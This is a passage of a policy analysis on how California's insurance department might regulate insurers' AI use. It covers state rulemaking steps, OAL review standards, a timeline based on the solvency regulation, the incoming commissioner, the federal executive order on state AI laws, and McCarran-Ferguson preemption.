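Suppose the department later decides to require that a person check the photograph before an insurer declines to insure a home because of an image score. To start the formal procedure, the department would need at least the text of the regulation, the notice, an estimate of the costs to businesses and government, and an initial statement of reasons. That statement has to describe the problem, explain why the regulation is necessary and identify the facts the department relies on.

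The survey could supply some of those facts, such as the number of insurers that decline homes automatically. But using them could conflict with a promise to keep insurers' answers confidential. If the department puts only combined figures in the record, insurers and consumer groups can comment on the totals but can't check the answers behind them. The department should therefore decide how it will use the answers before it promises confidentiality. If it adds new evidence after the notice, it must give the public 15 days to comment on it.

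The economic analysis is more demanding for a "major regulation", which Public.Law's *Government Code section 11342.548* defines as one whose economic impact the agency estimates at more than $50 million. For example, a rule that cost 500 insurers an average of $110,000 each would total $55 million and qualify. The department would have to prepare a standardized assessment for the California Department of Finance to review and comment on, as that agency's *Major Regulations* explains. A rule requiring a short notice in refusal letters would probably stay well below the threshold, but one requiring every insurer to test every model might exceed it.

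The public has at least 45 days to comment in writing after the notice. The department can schedule a hearing, and must hold one if anyone asks at least 15 days before the comment period ends. It must then answer each relevant comment by explaining how it changed the proposal or why it rejected the suggestion.

Revisions can add time. If the department changed the human-review rule to cover drone photographs as well as aerial ones, people could probably have foreseen the change from the notice, so 15 more days of comment would be enough. Extending the rule to auto claims would probably need a new notice and another 45 days of comment.

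The department has one year from the notice to send the complete file to OAL, which has 30 working days to approve or reject it. If OAL misses that deadline, the law treats the regulation as approved, according to *OAL's Disapproval Process for Regulations* (Micheli, 2022).

OAL can't reject a regulation because it dislikes the policy. It checks that the agency followed the procedure and applies six standards, which a flowchart from the California Department of Consumer Affairs lists as authority, reference, consistency, clarity, non-duplication and necessity. Three of these could be difficult for an AI rule:

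- Authority means that a statute gives the department the power to adopt the rule. This is the likely weak point of a right to human review.
- Clarity means that the people affected can easily understand the rule. An order to "test models for bias" could fail because it doesn't name a test or define a model.
- Necessity means that the record contains substantial evidence of the need for the rule. The survey would help here if it showed, for example, that many insurers never check their image scores against inspections.

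Approved regulations usually take effect on the first day of a quarter. A regulation that the Office of Administrative Law files with the Secretary of State between September and November takes effect on January 1, unless the agency has asked for a later date or shown good cause for an earlier one. Insurers can challenge the regulation in court after it takes effect.

### A different route for rules on rates

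An AI rule about home and auto rates might not go through the state's full rulemaking procedure. In the California Department of Insurance's *Notice of Proposed Action and Public Hearing* (2024), on catastrophe models, Lara relied on an exemption for regulations that set rates. The department still held a public hearing.

The California Office of Administrative Law (OAL)'s *Recent Actions* classifies the department's regulation to remove marital status from auto rating as "File and Print Only", meaning OAL files and publishes the text without applying its usual standards. A ban on a particular data source in rating models would closely resemble this regulation, but a rule about claims software would not, so the department might have to split a broad set of AI rules in two.

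The exemption doesn't necessarily save much time. The department published its catastrophe model notice in August 2024 and finalized the regulation that December, only slightly faster than it completed the solvency regulation under the full procedure. The exemption mainly reduces outside scrutiny. A rate rule could avoid OAL's tests of clarity and necessity, and it would fall outside the definition of a major regulation, which includes only rules that OAL reviews. Consumer advocates might welcome a faster way to limit algorithms, but a later commissioner could use the same process to loosen those limits.

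### The solvency regulation as a timetable

The department's long-term solvency regulation, which Lara finalized in autumn 2026, went through the full procedure and also deals with AI.

| Step | Legal time limit | Solvency regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Early workshop | None | November 14, 2025 |
| Formal notice | Starts the one-year limit | June 12, 2026 |
| End of public comment | At least 45 days after the notice | July 28, 2026 |
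| Submission to OAL | Within one year of the notice | About September 15, 2026 |
| Decision by OAL | 30 working days | By early November 2026 |

The submission date comes from the number OAL gave the file. Preparation took longer than the formal steps. Seven months passed between the workshop and the notice, and less than five between the notice and November 2, when Insurance Journal reported that Lara had finalized the regulation.

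If an AI regulation kept to the same intervals after the December workshop, the formal notice would appear in July 2027 and OAL would finish its review around the end of November. The regulation would take effect in January 2028 if OAL filed it by November 30, or in April if OAL filed it later. This schedule is probably optimistic, because the department already had a draft when it held the solvency workshop. For AI, it still has to read the answers and decide whether to write one.

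The solvency regulation requires insurers to plan for risks but gives them few instructions about AI. According to the notice in the California Office of Administrative Law's *California Regulatory Notice Register* (2026), insurers with more than $50 million in annual premiums nationwide have to assess emerging risks, including those from technology, to their underwriting, investments or operations. They must then plan their responses, with projections for 2030, 2040 and 2050. Under the notice, they have until January 1, 2028, to assemble this material, which examiners will see in confidence at the next financial examination.

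AI became more prominent as the proposal developed. The draft in the California Department of Insurance's *Workshop Text of Regulation* (2025) mentioned large datasets, data quality and cybersecurity, but not AI by name. By June 2026, the department's *‘Resilience is a global responsibility’* (2026) listed the misuse of AI in its headline material as one of the threats the regulation would protect consumers from. That description overstates the protection, since an insurer could comply without changing how it treats its customers.

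The regulation also covers only insurers that are legally based in California. The department estimated that there were 106 and that complying would cost them an average of about $1,400 each. It expected its own staff to spend 846 more hours a year, or about 30 hours for each of its roughly 28 annual examinations. An AI regulation aimed at consumer harm would need to cover out-of-state insurers that sell policies in California, and checking models would take examiners far longer than reading plans. The extra work is a reason to begin with the systems that affect the most customers.

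### The change of commissioner

Lara cannot run for another term, and his current one ends on January 4, 2027, five days after the survey deadline. He could issue a bulletin before then, but the department would not have had time to analyze the answers properly. His successor, Jane Kim, will therefore decide whether to publish results, issue guidance, propose a regulation or drop the subject.

Kim is an attorney and consumer advocate who served on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors from 2011 to 2019. Jergler (2026) reports in *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms* that her platform included more transparency from insurers, making sure premiums go toward paying claims, and disaster insurance for everyone. Her promise of transparency fits well with disclosure rules for AI, but it is too general to show whether she would support a bias test or a right to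 human review.

Her largest proposal is a mandatory public program to cover wildfire risk for existing homes. It would need the support of lawmakers and the governor. If it went ahead, it would require a great deal of work from the department, which could leave less time for AI rules. The two could also overlap, because premiums would depend partly on each home's wildfire risk, which the program would have to measure for millions of homes. The state would then have to answer the same questions about errors and explanations that it now asks insurers.

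Kim's transition committee includes people who are likely to disagree about new rules. Insurance Journal lists Doug Heller of the Consumer Federation of America, two staff members of the advocacy group Public Citizen, and Denni Ritter of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, the only insurer trade association listed. The committee also includes two legislators: Lisa Calderon, who chairs the Assembly Insurance Committee, and Caroline Menjivar, a member of the Senate Insurance Committee. Their support would be useful if Kim decided the department needed a new statute. The committee only gives advice, so its membership is weak evidence of what Kim will do.

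### What insurers and consumer groups want

Insurers' trade groups have generally resisted new rules on AI. They criticized the NAIC's questions for examiners before the pilot began. When the NAIC asked in 2025 whether it should draft a model law on AI, industry groups mostly said that existing laws and the Model Bulletin were enough, while consumer representatives supported one.

The industry's argument is reasonable in states that have adopted the Model Bulletin, because a second set of requirements could add paperwork without protecting anyone better. The argument is less convincing in California, which does not appear to have adopted the bulletin. Insurers could reasonably ask the department to copy the bulletin's requirements instead of writing its own, which would leave national companies with little extra to do. To make those requirements enforceable, the department would probably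 have to adopt them as a regulation.

Insurers can also argue that rules written now will become outdated. A regulation that took effect in 2028 but relied on survey answers from 2026 might describe systems that companies had already replaced. This is a good argument against prescribing a particular technique, but a weak one against requiring a result. A rule requiring insurers to correct refusals based on faulty photographs would make sense whatever software read the photographs.

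Consumer groups differ in what they want. Consumer Watchdog's founder has argued that discriminatory algorithms already violate California law, which is an argument for enforcing the laws in place. Consumer Reports wants insurers to be required to look for less discriminatory models, a duty that would be easier to impose through a regulation or statute. The groups could support both approaches, but a department with limited staff may have to choose which to pursue first.

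The solvency regulation gives some idea of how consumer groups and insurers may respond to a formal proposal. In their letter *California Department of Insurance Long-Term Solvency Planning Proposal Response* (2025), Public Citizen and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund supported the idea and asked for stronger requirements. Insurers were reluctant, according to the headline of Hilton (2025), *California proposes greater ‘solvency’ oversight of insurers; industry balks*. Lara adopted the regulation within a year of those reactions despite the insurers' opposition, but it mainly required planning and documents. Insurers would have more reason to fight a rule that limited how they set prices.

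A new proposal in Connecticut, another state in the NAIC pilot, would require more than documents. Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, reported on December 4 that insurers there would also need a way to halt unauthorized actions by AI. This requirement would matter most for agentic systems. Kim could borrow from the proposal, and insurers that operate in both states would probably prefer that to a different set of tests in each.

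### The federal order against state AI laws

In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order intended to discourage states from regulating AI. According to *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026), the order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that are more than "minimally burdensome". It also told the Commerce Department to list problematic state rules, and threatened to restrict money from a broadband program and other grants.

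An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law, ordinarily depends on the Constitution, an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorized. The administration would therefore have to persuade a court that California's rule violated one of these.

Levy reported that, as of June 2026, the White House had given no indication that it had sued a state or withheld money under the order. Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such rules from a budget bill. A new bipartisan draft in the House drew strong criticism from members of both parties in June 2026. State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025.

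The White House has said it won't target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. A rule that helped homeowners correct mistaken roof scores would fit that description well. A rule requiring bias tests might not, though its supporters also consider it consumer protection. In its order, the administration criticized Colorado's general AI law, arguing that a ban on algorithmic discrimination could force models to produce false results. It could object for the same reason to a rule that made insurers set premiums that differ from their most accurate predictions.

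### How far the McCarran-Ferguson Act would protect an AI rule

State insurance rules have a protection from federal law that most state AI laws lack. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute does not override a state law enacted to regulate "the business of insurance" unless the federal statute specifically relates to that business. A general federal law against state AI rules might therefore leave California's insurance rules in place.

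The protection depends on what the state rule covers. In *Union Labor Life Insurance Co. v. Pireno* (1982), the Supreme Court considered three factors in deciding whether a practice is part of the business of insurance: whether it spreads policyholders' risk, whether it is integral to the relationship between insurer and policyholder, and whether it is limited to companies in the insurance industry.

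A bias test for home premiums fits these factors well, because insurers spread risk by setting premiums, and the price is a central part of their relationship with the customer.

The question is harder for claims software. In *Pireno*, an insurer had asked an outside committee of chiropractors whether treatments and charges were reasonable, and the Court held that this was not the business of insurance. An insurer that buys a vendor's opinion on a claim is doing something similar. But *Pireno* concerned an antitrust exemption. In *Department of the Treasury v. Fabe* (1993), the Court read the protection for state laws more broadly and included laws aimed at making sure insurers carry out their contracts. A rule requiring a fair review before an insurer denies a claim should therefore qualify for that protection, even if the insurer uses outside software.

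Rules for vendors would be more vulnerable. A requirement that insurers test the roof scores they buy would still regulate how insurers treat applicants. But if California required the software company to register and open its models to inspection, the company could argue that it sells image analysis, not insurance. The department could reduce this risk by placing the duty on insurers and letting them pass it on to vendors through their contracts. A rule about the software an insurer uses to hire its own staff would have little or no protection.

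The McCarran-Ferguson Act would also help California against a claim that it was burdening interstate commerce, one of the grounds for lawsuits that the executive order suggests. Courts have long held that the act removes most of the limits the Commerce Clause places on state insurance regulation. The act does not protect against other constitutional claims. A vendor or insurer could argue, for example, that a required notice about AI violated its freedom of speech, although courts usually allow states to require short factual disclosures in commercial documents.

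Congress could remove the protection by passing a preemption law that specifically covers insurance, as it has already done for much of the Medicare Advantage program. Insurers that want to avoid state AI rules therefore have a reason to ask Congress to name insurance in any federal bill, and state regulators have a reason to ask for an explicit exception. McCarran-Ferguson also doesn't guarantee a state its federal grants, so California would need other legal arguments if the administration withheld broadband money over an insurance rule.

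In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to strike down a California law that required insurers to disclose information about policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The law was meant to help Holocaust survivors and their families, but the Court held that it interfered with the president's foreign policy and that McCarran-Ferguson did not protect it. Trump has justified restraining state AI laws partly by the race with China, so the administration could try a similar argument against an AI rule for insurers. That argument would be much weaker, because the earlier case involved agreements with foreign governments, while an AI rule would concern how insurers treat customers in California. John Garamendi, the commissioner who defended the disclosure law, is now a member of Congress and a special adviser to Kim's transition.
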